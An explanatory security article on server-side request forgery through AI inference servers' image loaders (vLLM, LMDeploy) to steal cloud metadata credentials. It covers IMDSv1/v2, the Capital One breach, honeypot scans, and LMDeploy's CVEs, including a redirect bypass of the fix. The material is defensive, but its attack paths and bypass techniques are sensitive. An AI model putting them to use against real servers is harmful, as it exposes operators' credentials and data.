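# Cloud metadata credentials and AI inference servers: how attackers reach them and how to prevent it

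## What a metadata service is and why an inference server can be made to query it

Cloud metadata credentials are temporary keys to an organisation's cloud account. A virtual machine in the cloud can collect them without a password from a metadata service at an internal address. This saves administrators work, but an outsider who can make a program on the machine fetch an address they choose may also be able to collect the keys. Inference servers are programs that load a trained AI model and answer requests to it over a network. Many are open to this attack because they download images, audio and video from links that users send. vLLM and LMDeploy are two open-source examples.

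### Why cloud machines need credentials

A company that rents computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud usually also has files in storage buckets, databases and other machines there. Its programs use these by sending requests to the provider, which has to know who sent each one. On AWS, programs sign these requests with a secret key, so a program that reads even one private file from storage at start-up needs a way to get a key.

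Copying a key onto every machine, the obvious solution, is awkward for reasons AWS explains in *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* (EC2 is its virtual machine service). AWS starts some machines automatically for the customer, for instance when load rises, and each of them needs the key delivered safely. Someone must also replace every copy whenever the key changes. A key stored in a file or in source code can also leak, and it keeps working until somebody notices.

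AWS's alternative is the role, a set of cloud permissions that an administrator gives to a machine instead of a person, such as permission to read one storage bucket and write to one log. Many machines can share a role, and a change to it applies to all of them. Each machine can have only one role at a time, so all the programs on it that rely on the role have the same permissions, regardless of what each one needs.

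Nobody has to store a key for the role, because AWS generates temporary credentials for it and makes each new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires. A set consists of an access key, a secret key and a session token. Anyone who has all three can act with the role's permissions until they expire.

### How a program collects them

Programs on the machine get the credentials from the metadata service, which AWS calls the Instance Metadata Service, or IMDS. The service also provides information about the machine, its network and its storage. Its address is 169.254.169.254, a "link-local" address, which works only on the local connection, so outsiders cannot reach it across the internet. SANS, a security training organisation, says that Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle typically use the same address.

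AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how this works in IMDSv1, the original version. A program sends a plain HTTP GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page, to a path that ends in the role's name. The service returns a small text document with the three values and an expiry time. The program needs no password, special header or earlier step. Most programmers never see this exchange because AWS's software libraries handle it. The credentials also work away from the machine, which AWS mentions as a way to test a role's permissions, but this also lets a thief use them from another computer.

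IMDSv1 requires only that a request come from the machine, and does not identify the program that sends it. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes AWS documentation, which warns that the data "is not protected by authentication or cryptographic methods" and that potentially any software on the machine can view it.

Whether this counts as a flaw is debatable. In 2019, when AWS introduced IMDSv2, which requires a session token before it answers, the company still called the older version "fully secure". AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* presents the token as extra protection against mistakes elsewhere, in badly configured firewalls and proxies or in vulnerable applications. That is right in a narrow sense, because a remote attacker does need such a mistake, but the design makes the mistake very damaging.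 AWS's instructions for collecting credentials warn about services that make HTTP calls on a user's behalf, such as proxies, web page validators and some XML processors. These programs run on the machine and fetch what strangers ask them to fetch. An inference server that downloads pictures for its users poses the same risk.

### Server-side request forgery

Security researchers call the mistake server-side request forgery (SSRF). MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it roughly as a web server retrieving the contents of an address it receives without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. The attacker gains the server's position in the network. A request to 169.254.169.254 from the attacker's home cannot reach the victim's metadata service, but the same request from the victim's server can.

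An SSRF flaw in an application leads to stolen credentials only if three other conditions are met, and each can fail while the others hold. Short accounts often skip these conditions. Datadog's *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service*, for example, goes from the flaw to the theft of the machine's credentials in one sentence.

The attack works only if the server can reach the metadata service. A firewall rule on the machine can prevent this even when the application would fetch any address. PortSwigger's *Blind SSRF vulnerabilities* describes a related case that testers often see, in which the application looks up the name of a host they control but no HTTP request follows, typically because the network blocks the connection.

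The metadata service must then answer the request and return something useful to the attacker. IMDSv1 answers any plain request, while IMDSv2 rejects requests without a session token. On an AWS machine without its own role, the service can still supply an "instance identity" credential, but only a few AWS services accept it.

Finally, the reply has to reach the attacker. In readable SSRF the attacker sees its content, while in blind SSRF the attacker learns at most that the server made the request, or whether it succeeded. PortSwigger notes that blind flaws "cannot be trivially exploited to retrieve sensitive data", though attackers can use them to probe other internal systems and, in some situations, to run code. Searchlight Cyber's *Novel SSRF Technique Involving HTTP Redirect Loops* (2025) describes flaws that are blind by accident, because the application fetches the address but fails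 to parse the reply and returns only a generic error.

That last case matters for vision models because a credentials document is text, and a program that expects a picture will normally fail to decode it. The attacker then sees only what the server reports about the failure, and a bare error message reveals only that something went wrong. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), a security company's account of an attack on a decoy LMDeploy server, describes fetched content as "returned to the model". It adds that when the address belonged to a database, the error was enough to confirm an open port. An attacker can use that to map a network, but needs the credentials themselves to sign a request to AWS.

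### What is particular to inference servers

Much of the software that calls AI models uses OpenAI's API request format, and many inference servers accept the same format so that existing programs work with them unchanged. A request to a vision model contains a list of messages, each of which can include both text and images. OpenAI's *Images and vision* lists three ways to supply an image: a web address, the image data encoded as Base64 text, or the ID of a file uploaded earlier. In the widely copied chat format, the web address goes into a field named `image_url`.

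When a company runs its own inference server, that server downloads the links in users' requests from inside the company's network, whereas OpenAI's machines handle links sent to OpenAI. vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* documents this as an ordinary feature. By default, the server waits up to 5 seconds to fetch an image and up to 30 to fetch a video from the matching `video_url` field. The download itself is not a bug, but letting the user pick any destination can be a flaw. An operator who can accept larger requests could refuse links altogether and take images as base64, which needs no download.

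vLLM's developers are open about the danger. In vLLM's *Security* guide they warn that, without restrictions, a malicious user could supply media addresses that point to internal services, and they give 169.254.169.254 as an example. Their remedy is an allowlist of permitted hosts, which the operator has to set. Other software starts from the opposite end. In Dynamo, a serving system from NVIDIA, the default policy refuses plain `http://` addresses as well as hostnames that resolve to private or loopback addresses, and an operator who wants internal downloads must switch them on. Since programs normally query the metadata service over plain HTTP, that default would stop the simplest attempt.

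Inference servers also often answer anyone who can connect. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, attribute this to developers of AI serving software, who assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested this on Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. In a sample of 384, about 75% of requests to list the available models succeeded without credentials, as did 57% of requests to generate text.

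The best evidence on the scale of exposure is again about Ollama, which has no built-in authentication. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole IPv4 internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses with an Ollama server that answered, 16,059 of them on the last day, 13 February 2026. The five networks with the most servers all belonged to cloud or hosting providers. This matters because a machine in someone's office has no cloud metadata service to query. Xu and colleagues caution against applying their figures to vLLM and similar programs, whose defaults differ. The figures also don't show how many of the servers would fetch an address supplied by an attacker, or how many had a cloud role attached.

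An access key on the server gives only partial protection. vLLM's key covers only certain paths. The `/invocations` path, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, leads to the same inference functions, and vLLM leaves it open even when the operator has set a key. A key also doesn't stop a legitimate user with bad intentions, or an attacker who submits a link through a public website that holds the key and forwards visitors' image links to the server.

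What a thief could do with the credentials depends on the role. Sysdig says that machines serving vision models typically have broad roles that cover model files and training datasets, and often include the right to take on roles in other accounts. Sysdig gives no figures, so this is an experienced vendor's impression, but it is plausible. A server that loads its model from private cloud storage needs permission to read the model files. It doesn't need the training data, but a team that trains and serves models on similar machines can easily end up with one role for both jobs. AWS notes that people creating a role sometimes grant it more permissions than it needs.

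### The path of one request

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a vision model on a rented AWS machine with a GPU, the type of processor that most AI models run on. Customers send a link to a photograph of a room, and the model suggests a sofa. The machine's role lets it read the bucket with the model files and, because the same team trained the model, the bucket with the training photographs. An attacker who wants those photographs must complete seven steps.

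1. The attacker sends a normal-looking vision request whose media address leads to the metadata service instead of a picture. For this the attacker must be able to get a request to the inference server, directly or through the retailer's website.
2. The server accepts the address. Either it does not check destinations, or its check has a gap.
3. The server connects to 169.254.169.254. The network has to allow it: a firewall rule or other egress control (a limit on outgoing connections) that covers this address would end the attempt.
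4. The metadata service answers with the role's credentials. It must still accept the plain IMDSv1 request, and the machine must have a role.
5. The content of that answer reaches the attacker. This requires readable SSRF, for example a reply that repeats the text the server fetched.
6. The attacker uses the three values to sign requests to AWS from another computer. The credentials must not have expired, and the retailer must not have restricted them to its own machine or network.
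7. AWS carries out the requests and the attacker downloads the photographs. The role has to permit exactly that.

An attacker who does not know the role's name normally has to request it from the metadata service first. The attacker must therefore complete steps 1 to 5 twice, which gives a defender a second chance to notice the attack.

A single failed condition would protect the photographs, but the conditions tend to hold or fail together. An operator who never set an allowlist may well have left IMDSv1 on and given the machine whatever role was available, in which case steps 2, 4 and 7 would all work for the attacker. Step 5 is less predictable because it depends on details of the software that the operator may never have looked at.

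The standard catalogues cover parts of this path. CWE-918 (SSRF) describes the fault at step 2. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, marks this weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine learning products, and one of its examples is an AI toolkit that requested arbitrary addresses when loading images. The weakness was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses every year from 2021 to 2025. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, gave SSRF its own category in its 2021 top ten and placed it under broken access control in 2025.

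ATT&CK, a second MITRE catalogue, records what attackers do. Its technique T1552.005, "Cloud Instance Metadata API", corresponds to steps 3 to 5. It includes SSRF as one route, alongside the simpler case of an intruder who is already on the machine and queries the service directly. Using the credentials afterwards falls under a separate technique, Valid Accounts. AWS's version of the entry, *Unsecured Credentials*, adds the precondition that a vulnerable application runs on a machine where IMDSv2 is optional or not configured. This covers the conditions of steps 2 and 4, but not whether the application can reach the service or whether the reply gets back to the attacker.

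## The Capital One breach of 2019 and the metadata rules it led to

The best-known theft of credentials from a cloud machine happened in March 2019 at Capital One, an American bank and credit card company, and did not involve AI. An outsider got a web application firewall, a program that filters attacks out of a website's traffic, to return the credentials of its role. The breach has a much fuller public record than most because it led to a criminal trial and a regulator's penalty. AWS released IMDSv2 before the end of 2019.

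### The intrusion

On 17 July 2019, a stranger emailed Capital One's address for security reports to warn that some of the bank's data seemed to be in a file on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, by the FBI's case agent, Joel Martini (2019), the file contained the address of one of the bank's servers, three commands and a list of more than 700 storage folders or buckets. One command obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (for "web application firewall"). Another used the role to list the buckets, and the third copied their contents. The file was nearly three months old, but the commands still worked when Capital One tried them.

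The bank's logs show that an address belonging to a VPN provider, a service that hides where a connection comes from, tried to reach the data on 12 March. They also show that on 22 March someone used the firewall's role to list the buckets several times and copy files of credit card applications. Capital One told the FBI that this role does not normally list buckets. The logs therefore held a fairly clear sign of theft for almost four months before the bank learned of it from an outsider.

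The FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer whose full name was part of the file's web address. Capital One was one of many victims. *USA v. Thompson* (2025), a ruling on her sentence by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes how she used a script to scan millions of public AWS addresses, obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them. She also started new servers in some victims' accounts and used them to mine cryptocurrency at their expense. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) also lists a state agency, a public research university and a company that sells data protection among the victims.

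Narrow roles probably protected some of the organisations whose keys Thompson held, which would help explain the gap between 200 and 30. The judges write that she downloaded data "if the credentials permitted". The ruling does not discuss each organisation, so others may simply have been lucky.

Krebs on Security (2019), a journalist's site, reported that the role assigned to Capital One's firewall could list and read all the files in any bucket, although the firewall needed few permissions to do its job. Capital One estimates that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, while the Ninth Circuit puts the American figure at 98 million. Martini counts about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers in the stolen data. The bank had encrypted or replaced some sensitive fields, but names, addresses, dates of birth and credit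 histories were readable.

### What the court papers leave open

The court papers are clear about the firewall, the role and the copied files, but vaguer about how Thompson obtained the credentials. Neither Martini's account of the intrusion nor the indictment's description of the scheme mentions the metadata service or SSRF. In both, Thompson sends commands through a misconfigured firewall to a server, and the commands obtain the credentials.

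Krebs on Security reported in August 2019 that the intruder had tricked the firewall into relaying requests to the metadata service. That month, AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that "we believe a SSRF attack was used", in a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. Schmidt added that SSRF "was not the primary factor" and blamed both the firewall's configuration and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". His partial admission is the best evidence that SSRF was used, because AWS had good reason to play down its own service's role.

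In 2022, before the trial, Thompson's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the hacking charges because the victims' servers had automatically given her credentials in response to legitimate commands. The government replied that the servers had done so by "mistake, not authorization". Both sides thus agreed that the servers had given her the credentials, which is how IMDSv1 behaves. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022) held that being technically able to enter a computer is different from having its owner's permission.

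An analyst writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offered a competing reading. Working from the FBI complaint, the analyst concluded that "we simply don't know" how the server was breached. To simulate the attack, the analyst assumed that Thompson had a shell, meaning she could run her own commands on the machine. Martini's wording, that the firewall let commands "reach and be executed by" the server, would also fit this assumption.

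The attacker much more likely relayed requests through the firewall than had a shell on it, but the distinction matters because IMDSv2's session token stops only an attacker who is limited to making the firewall forward simple requests. An AWS spokesperson told CRN that the attacker could have replaced the SSRF technique with "a number of other methods given the level of access already gained". If that is right, IMDSv2 might not have prevented the theft, but a role that could not read the credit card applications would have.

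### Who paid

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates American national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving important systems to the public cloud without first setting up effective risk assessment, and for being slow to correct this. LexBlog, a network of lawyers' blogs, points out that the regulator's orders and press release never explicitly mention the breach, though they plainly follow from it. The Federal Reserve issued a separate order against the parent company. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* reports that the OCC has since ended its order.

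Capital One also settled its customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. A jury convicted Thompson in June 2022. The judge sentenced her to the about 100 days she had already served plus five years of probation, and ordered her to pay over $40 million in restitution. The Ninth Circuit threw out the sentence in March 2025 as unreasonably light. The same judge then imposed time served again, this time with five years of supervised release, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital one hacker*.

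AWS received none of these penalties. Later in 2019, Senators Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. They wrote that Google had built mandatory protection against SSRF into its cloud in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017. They also wrote that AWS had known of the danger since a researcher demonstrated it publicly in 2014. CIO Dive reports that the senators said another researcher had urged AWS in August 2018 to copy its competitors' precautions. AWS called the letter baseless.

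### How IMDSv2 works

The first danger AWS discusses in its announcement of IMDSv2 is a misconfigured web application firewall from another vendor, though the announcement does not mention Capital One. Under IMDSv2, a program gets credentials in four steps, which AWS's current software libraries carry out automatically.

1. The program sends the metadata service a PUT request, a type of HTTP request that normally uploads something. A header, which is a labelled line sent along with the request, gives the lifetime the program wants for its token, up to six hours.
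2. The service looks for another header, X-Forwarded-For. Proxies add this to a request they pass on, to record who sent it originally. If the header is there, the service issues no token.
3. Otherwise the service returns a secret token. By default the network packets that carry it may travel only one hop.
4. The program puts the token in a header on each later request, and an ordinary GET then returns the credentials as before. The token works only on the machine where the program obtained it.

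Requiring PUT provides most of the protection against a typical SSRF flaw, in which the attacker chooses only the address and the server requests it with GET. AWS examined firewalls from other vendors and found that the vast majority of the misconfigured ones would not pass on a PUT request. An image loader would not send one either, because it only downloads.

An attacker who can send a PUT must also read the token in the reply and copy it into a header of the next request, so a blind flaw is not enough even if it allows PUT. Few flaws let an attacker choose the method, set the headers and read the response.

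The X-Forwarded-For rule is for misconfigured reverse proxies, programs that pass requests on to other servers behind them. Common ones such as Apache and Squid normally add the header. Firewalls usually do not, because administrators want them to be invisible to the applications behind them. An image loader has no reason to add it either, so the rule makes no difference for an inference server that fetches a media address directly.

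The hop limit relies on a counter that every internet packet carries. The counter often starts at 64, and each device that forwards the packet subtracts one, discarding the packet if the counter reaches zero. AWS sets the counter to 1 on packets carrying the token. A program on the machine can receive these packets because they haven't been forwarded, but a machine wrongly set up as a router or VPN discards them instead of passing the token on.

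The hop limit also affects containers, which package a program with everything it needs and often have their own network. Forwarding the reply from the machine into such a container normally counts as a hop, so a limit of 1 keeps the token out. But the limit covers only the reply that carries the token, so if the machine still accepts IMDSv1, a container can get the credentials with a plain GET. The limit also doesn't stop a container that shares the machine's network, because the reply reaches it without an extra hop. And an operator whose containers legitimately rely on the machine's role may raise the limit to 2, which lets the token reach every other container on that network too. A more direct method, available in clusters, is a rule that blocks particular containers from reaching the metadata address.

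The six-hour lifetime limits only how long a program can query the metadata service with one token. Stolen credentials have their own expiry time and keep working after the token expires.

### What gets past the token

Ullrich (2026), who heads research at SANS's college, explains the main exception in */proxy/ URL scans with IP addresses*. He describes an SSRF flaw as a less capable version of an open proxy. A full proxy forwards whatever it receives, including the method and headers, and returns the whole reply, so an attacker can request a token through it and then use that token, much as a program on the machine would. The X-Forwarded-For rule catches some of these proxies, and the hop limit may catch others if they run in a container. AWS claims only that the scheme stops the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws.

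IMDSv2 also does not protect against code execution, and AWS did not design it to. The service issues tokens to an intruder's program on the machine just as it does to the operator's. An attacker who exploits a flaw to run code on an inference server can therefore get the credentials even if the administrator has configured the metadata service perfectly. A prompt can exploit a related weakness in hosted agents, such as those on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

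### Google Cloud and Azure

Google's and Microsoft's metadata services use a simpler test and require a fixed header on each request. Google's requires "Metadata-Flavor: Google", according to ldamoredev's technical notes, *Cloud Instance Metadata Endpoints*. Azure's requires "Metadata: true". Although these values are public and never change, they work because a server that fetches an address on someone else's behalf will not normally add an unusual header. According to a DEV Community tutorial on stealing credentials from a practice machine through a reverse proxy, any required header prevents the proxy from forming a valid request.

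AWS argues that a token is "always strictly more effective" than a fixed header. The company is comparing its own product with its competitors', but the logic is sound. An attacker who can pass the token test must be able to set headers, so could also have set a fixed one. But an attacker who can only add headers to GET requests still has no token to put in them. AWS says it found many SSRF flaws that let an attacker set arbitrary headers, so the difference matters in practice.

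The table applies these rules to four kinds of access, assuming that the machine has a role (or the equivalent on the other clouds) and that the server can reach the metadata service. "Yes" means that the service returns the credentials, though the attacker may not see them.

| Metadata service | Plain GET through an image loader | GET with headers the attacker chooses | Full proxy: any method, any headers, readable reply | Code running on the machine |
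|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, IMDSv1 still allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AWS, IMDSv2 required | No | No | Often, unless the forwarding rule or hop limit intervenes | Yes |
| Google Cloud | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Azure | No | Yes | Yes, if the proxy adds nothing the service rejects | Yes |

A plain GET request forged through an image loader therefore works on only one of the three clouds, AWS, and only on machines that still accept IMDSv1. This is still true if the loader follows a redirect with another plain GET.

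The split in AWS's row matters because AWS left both versions on by default when it released IMDSv2. A machine could therefore support the token scheme and still answer requests that ignored it, so IMDSv2 doesn't protect against SSRF until someone turns IMDSv1 off. For years, AWS customers had access to stronger protection than Google's and Microsoft's customers did, but it was optional.

### Why IMDSv1 is still in use

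InfoQ (2023) reported in November 2023 that AWS's new types of EC2 machine would use only IMDSv2 by default, although customers could still enable the old version to ease the transition. Two months later, the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose configuration checklists many auditors use, published an AWS benchmark that recommends allowing only IMDSv2, according to Plerion's *CIS AWS 5.6*.

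The 2023 change applied to new machine types, so an operator who rents a GPU machine of an older type has to check the setting. Machines already running at the time kept their configuration. Datadog Security Labs, a monitoring company's research group, has called teams "unfortunately slow" to adopt IMDSv2 despite its advantages.

Some of this is neglect, but there is a good reason for caution, because requiring IMDSv2 breaks any program that supports only the old method. Such programs tend to be inside machine images, the saved copies of a system from which a company starts new machines. Every machine started from a 2018 image has the libraries and start-up scripts of 2018. If one of those scripts fetches credentials with a plain GET, requiring a token could stop the machine from loading its model. Administrators may be reluctant to update any part of an inference server's image, because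 it bundles GPU drivers and model libraries in versions that work together.

One of the two tools AWS provides for the transition to IMDSv2 is a metric that counts the IMDSv1 requests on each machine. Once a machine can start up and do its normal work while the count stays at zero, AWS considers it safe to require IMDSv2. A week of monitoring could miss a script that uses IMDSv1 only once a month.

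The other is a label inside the credentials, `ec2:RoleDelivery`, which has the value 1.0 if the program collected them through IMDSv1 and 2.0 for IMDSv2. An administrator can write a rule for a storage bucket that refuses credentials labelled 1.0, so AWS would reject requests from a thief who got the keys with a plain GET. This suits a company that cannot yet change its old machines, provided that the programs that legitimately need the bucket have already moved to IMDSv2.

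### Mass scanning for metadata access

Attackers still look for machines that accept IMDSv1 requests. BeyondMachines' *Hacking campaign targets Amazon EC2 instance metadata via SSRF* (2025) summarises a campaign that F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, observed between 13 and 25 March 2025. The attackers used SSRF flaws in websites hosted on EC2 to seek credentials from IMDSv1.

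A year later Ullrich found a different pattern in the logs of SANS's honeypots, decoy servers that record whatever attackers send them. Over a weekend in March 2026 they received 23 requests, in 12 variants, that tried to use a decoy as a proxy to fetch metadata. Most of the variants disguised the metadata service's address by writing it as an IPv6 address or as one long number. A filter that searches for the text "169.254.169.254" will miss these forms, even though they lead to the same place, so a defence has to work out which address the server will connect to.

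*Simple Scans for Cloud Metadata Service* (Ullrich, 19 August 2026) describes a broader and cruder campaign. The scanner sent web servers a plain request with a `url` parameter that pointed to the list of roles in the metadata service. Ullrich could not match the request to any known vulnerability and thinks it was a generic attempt to find "some" flaw. He considers SSRF highly unlikely to succeed against IMDSv2, because a simple GET is no longer enough. He also notes that the metadata service can have an IPv6 address outside the link-local range, so a firewall rule that covers only the IPv4 address may not block all access.

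Decoys record attempts, so none of these reports shows how many real servers leaked credentials. The scans Ullrich describes would also usually miss an inference server's image loader, because they put the target in the request's web address, while a vision model takes the media address from the request's body. To use the image loader, an attacker has to send a properly formed model request, and the public documentation of OpenAI's format explains how to write one.

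## LMDeploy: an image address used against the server

On 22 April 2026, someone sent a request to a decoy server running LMDeploy, an open-source inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The request contained a media address that led to the AWS metadata service. Versions of LMDeploy before 0.12.3 downloaded from any address a user supplied, a flaw listed as CVE-2026-33626. Two weeks before this request, the developers had released a fix that checks the address first, but researchers have since published two ways around the check. Several accounts say these flaws expose cloud credentials, but none of the published tests demonstrates this.

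### The missing check

Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, found the first flaw and confirmed it in February 2026. GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, reproduces his advisory, including the faulty code. The function `load_image()` passed any address starting with "http" to `requests`, a widely used Python library for downloading, without checking where it led. It therefore treated the metadata service the same way as a photograph on a public website. A second function, `encode_image_base64()`, had the same fault.

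By default, LMDeploy accepted connections from other machines and did not require an access key. Unless the operator had changed these settings or put a firewall in front of the server, anyone who could reach it could choose what it downloaded.

LMDeploy is a fairly small project. Sysdig counted 7,798 GitHub stars, about a tenth as many as vLLM or Ollama has. Star counts are a poor guide to how many LMDeploy servers are open to the internet.

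Version 0.12.3 added a function named `_is_safe_url()`, which looks up the IP address behind a link before the download starts. According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764*, it refuses every address that is not reachable on the public internet, including the machine's own "loopback" address (127.0.0.1), private networks and the link-local range of the metadata service. Stepansky had proposed blocking five specific ranges. The broader rule is safer because nobody has to think of every range in advance. Because the function checks the IP address rather than the text of the link, it should also catch the metadata address written as one long number, a disguise that Ullrich found in his logs.

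The package tracker ecosyste.ms dates the fixed version, 0.12.3, to 8 April, ten days before the project published its advisory. But in April the project announced on PyPI, the site from which most Python programmers install packages, that it had used up its storage quota there and could not upload prebuilt packages for version 0.12.2 or later. Operators who updated from PyPI would therefore probably have stayed on a vulnerable version. The fixed version was available on GitHub, to download or build from source. For operators who could not update, Sysdig suggested using a proxy to strip media addresses from requests, or switching off vision models.

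### Eight minutes on a decoy

The advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page at 15:04 UTC on 21 April, and Sysdig's researchers set up a decoy running a vulnerable LMDeploy shortly afterwards. The first attempt to exploit it came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory was published. The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes, all from one IP address in Hong Kong. Six of the requests used the image loader.

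| Time (UTC) | Target | Through the image loader? | What the attacker could hope to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:35:22 | AWS metadata service | Yes | The name of the machine's role |
| 03:37:45 | Redis, a database often used as a cache, on the same machine | Yes | Whether it is running |
| 03:41:07 | An outside website that records visits | Yes | Whether the server fetches links and can reach the internet |
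| By 03:41:58 | The server's front page, its list of functions, and a text question to a second model (three requests) | No | What the server offers |
| 03:42:35 | A function that disconnects one LMDeploy engine from another | No | Whether it accepts strangers |
| 03:43:17 | A second web service on the same machine | Yes | Whether it is running |
| 03:43:36 | MySQL, another database, on the same machine | Yes | Whether it is running |
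| 03:43:53 | The standard web port on the same machine | Yes | Whether it is in use |

The choice of targets makes sense because, according to Sysdig, operators often run Redis beside an inference server to cache prompts, and MySQL to meter usage. The image loader could not have sent commands to either database, but an attacker who later found a way to do so would know which databases were there.

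The first request is almost a copy of the example in Stepansky's advisory, with the same model name and metadata address. Sysdig notes that no exploit code was on GitHub or in the major exploit collections at the time. It argues that generative AI is shortening the time between advisory and attack, because a model can write an exploit from a detailed description. That may well be true of harder flaws, but in this case an attacker needed only to copy the example.

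The figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes depends on the starting point. Counting from 18 April, when the advisory appeared on LMDeploy's own GitHub page, gives three and a half days. Sysdig leaves this period out because outsiders cannot easily search for such notices and would have to watch that particular project. Defenders had two weeks from the fixed release. Sysdig's figure measures the delay before the first attempt it saw. Its decoy did not exist until after the main advisory, so there may have been earlier attempts that it could not record. The figure still supports Sysdig's conclusion that monthly updates are too slow.

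The rest of the evidence comes from one visitor to one decoy. Sysdig notes that the Hong Kong address may have been a proxy, a VPN or a rented machine. The visitor could have been a criminal or a researcher curious about exposed servers, since both use websites that record visits. The request to disconnect an engine did not specify which one, so it looks more like a probe than sabotage.

Sysdig also draws some conclusions more confidently than its evidence supports. It attributes the last three probes, which fell within 36 seconds, to a script, but they were 19 and 17 seconds apart, and a person editing a request by hand could keep up that pace. It suggests that the visitor switched models because some vision models refuse suspicious input. But the server has to download an image before any model can see it, so a refusal would come too late to stop the download. The one request to the second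 model that Sysdig describes in detail did not contain a media address.

Later summaries left out that Sysdig had reported only one session, on its own machine, and no victim. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33847* (2026), an entry in another security company's database, describes the session as "real-world exploitation" in which attackers "targeted GPU inference nodes to harvest cloud credentials".

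### What reaches the caller

Stepansky's attack scenario has four steps, ending with "Attacker receives cloud credentials", but his demonstration stops before that. He started a small web server on his own computer, called `load_image()` directly with that server's address, and saw the request arrive. The address contained the words "stolen_data=AWS_SECRET_KEY", which he had put there himself. The test shows the flaw, which is that the function will contact an internal address, but it did not involve a metadata service, a model or a reply to a user.

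The metadata address in the advisory's example returns only the name of the role, so an attacker would have to send a second request to get the credentials. Sysdig also classifies requests to that address as credential theft, but the visitor to its decoy never made the second request, perhaps because the first reply contained nothing readable. Sysdig does not report what the decoy sent back, and it describes only what "would" happen on a real server.

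The code gives some reason to expect that an attacker could not read the reply. `load_image()` has to produce a Pillow image object, and Pillow, Python's usual image library, cannot decode a role name or a credentials document. Whether the attacker sees any of the reply then depends largely on how LMDeploy handles the failure.

If the server passes Pillow's error on to the user, the attacker would see the credentials only if some other code added the downloaded text to the message, because the standard error does not quote it. If the server hides the failure and gives the model a blank picture, the model has nothing to describe. Asked about credentials, it might invent some, and the attacker would have to try them to find out they were fake. If the server drops the request, the attacker learns only how long it took, which can still help to tell an open port from a closed one. Sysdig's description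 of the content as "returned to the model" fits none of these cases well, because a vision model receives pixels and a text file has none.

The other faulty function, `encode_image_base64()`, could return credentials intact if it encodes a download without first decoding it as an image and a remote user can read the result. This is possible because Base64 can turn any data into text. Stepansky lists the function as affected but gives no request that would do this.

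For real pictures, the flaw is readable SSRF. If an internal web server serves scanned documents, dashboard charts or security camera images without a password, the image loader can decode them and the model will describe them to whoever asked. The furniture retailer's training photographs would be at risk if a colleague had put copies on an internal website, even if the machine had no role.

The visitor's behaviour also fits a blind flaw better than a readable one. Sysdig calls the request to the outside website a standard way to confirm blind SSRF. Someone who could read the server's downloads would have needed it less, though it also tests whether the server can reach the internet. On the published evidence, an attacker could use CVE-2026-33626 to map a network and perhaps to view internal pictures. Credential theft is possible in principle, but nobody has shown it. If the machine requires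 IMDSv2, the attacker could not even get the role name.

### Redirects that skipped the check

A web server can answer a download request with a redirect, which tells the client to fetch the content from another address. The `requests` library follows redirects automatically. The check in version 0.12.3 tested only the address in the user's request, and security researcher George Chen found that LMDeploy then followed redirects to any address. An attacker could set up a public website, whose address would pass the check, and have it redirect the server to the metadata service or to a program on the server's own machine. This vulnerability, CVE-2026-63764, affects versions up to and including 0.14.0.

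Installing 0.12.3, as advised in April, therefore protected operators from attackers who only copied an example, but not from those who also ran a website. OX Security confirmed the bypass on a local installation of 0.14.0.

OX lists cloud credential theft first among the consequences, but the severity rating in the same article contradicts this. The rating uses CVSS, a standard that scores flaws from 0 to 10 and records the reasons in a string of letters called a vector. Version 4.0 rates how far an attacker can read data, change it or make it unavailable, separately for the flawed system and for other systems. VulnCheck registered the flaw, and its first advisory, *lmdeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass of Private-IP Guard*, scored it 9.2. The vector recorded a high impact on changing data and none on reading it, for both the server and other systems. Taken literally,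 this means the attacker could alter internal data but not see it, which is nearly the reverse of what a forced download does. The American vulnerability database's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-63764 Detail* (2026), displayed the same score without an assessment of its own.

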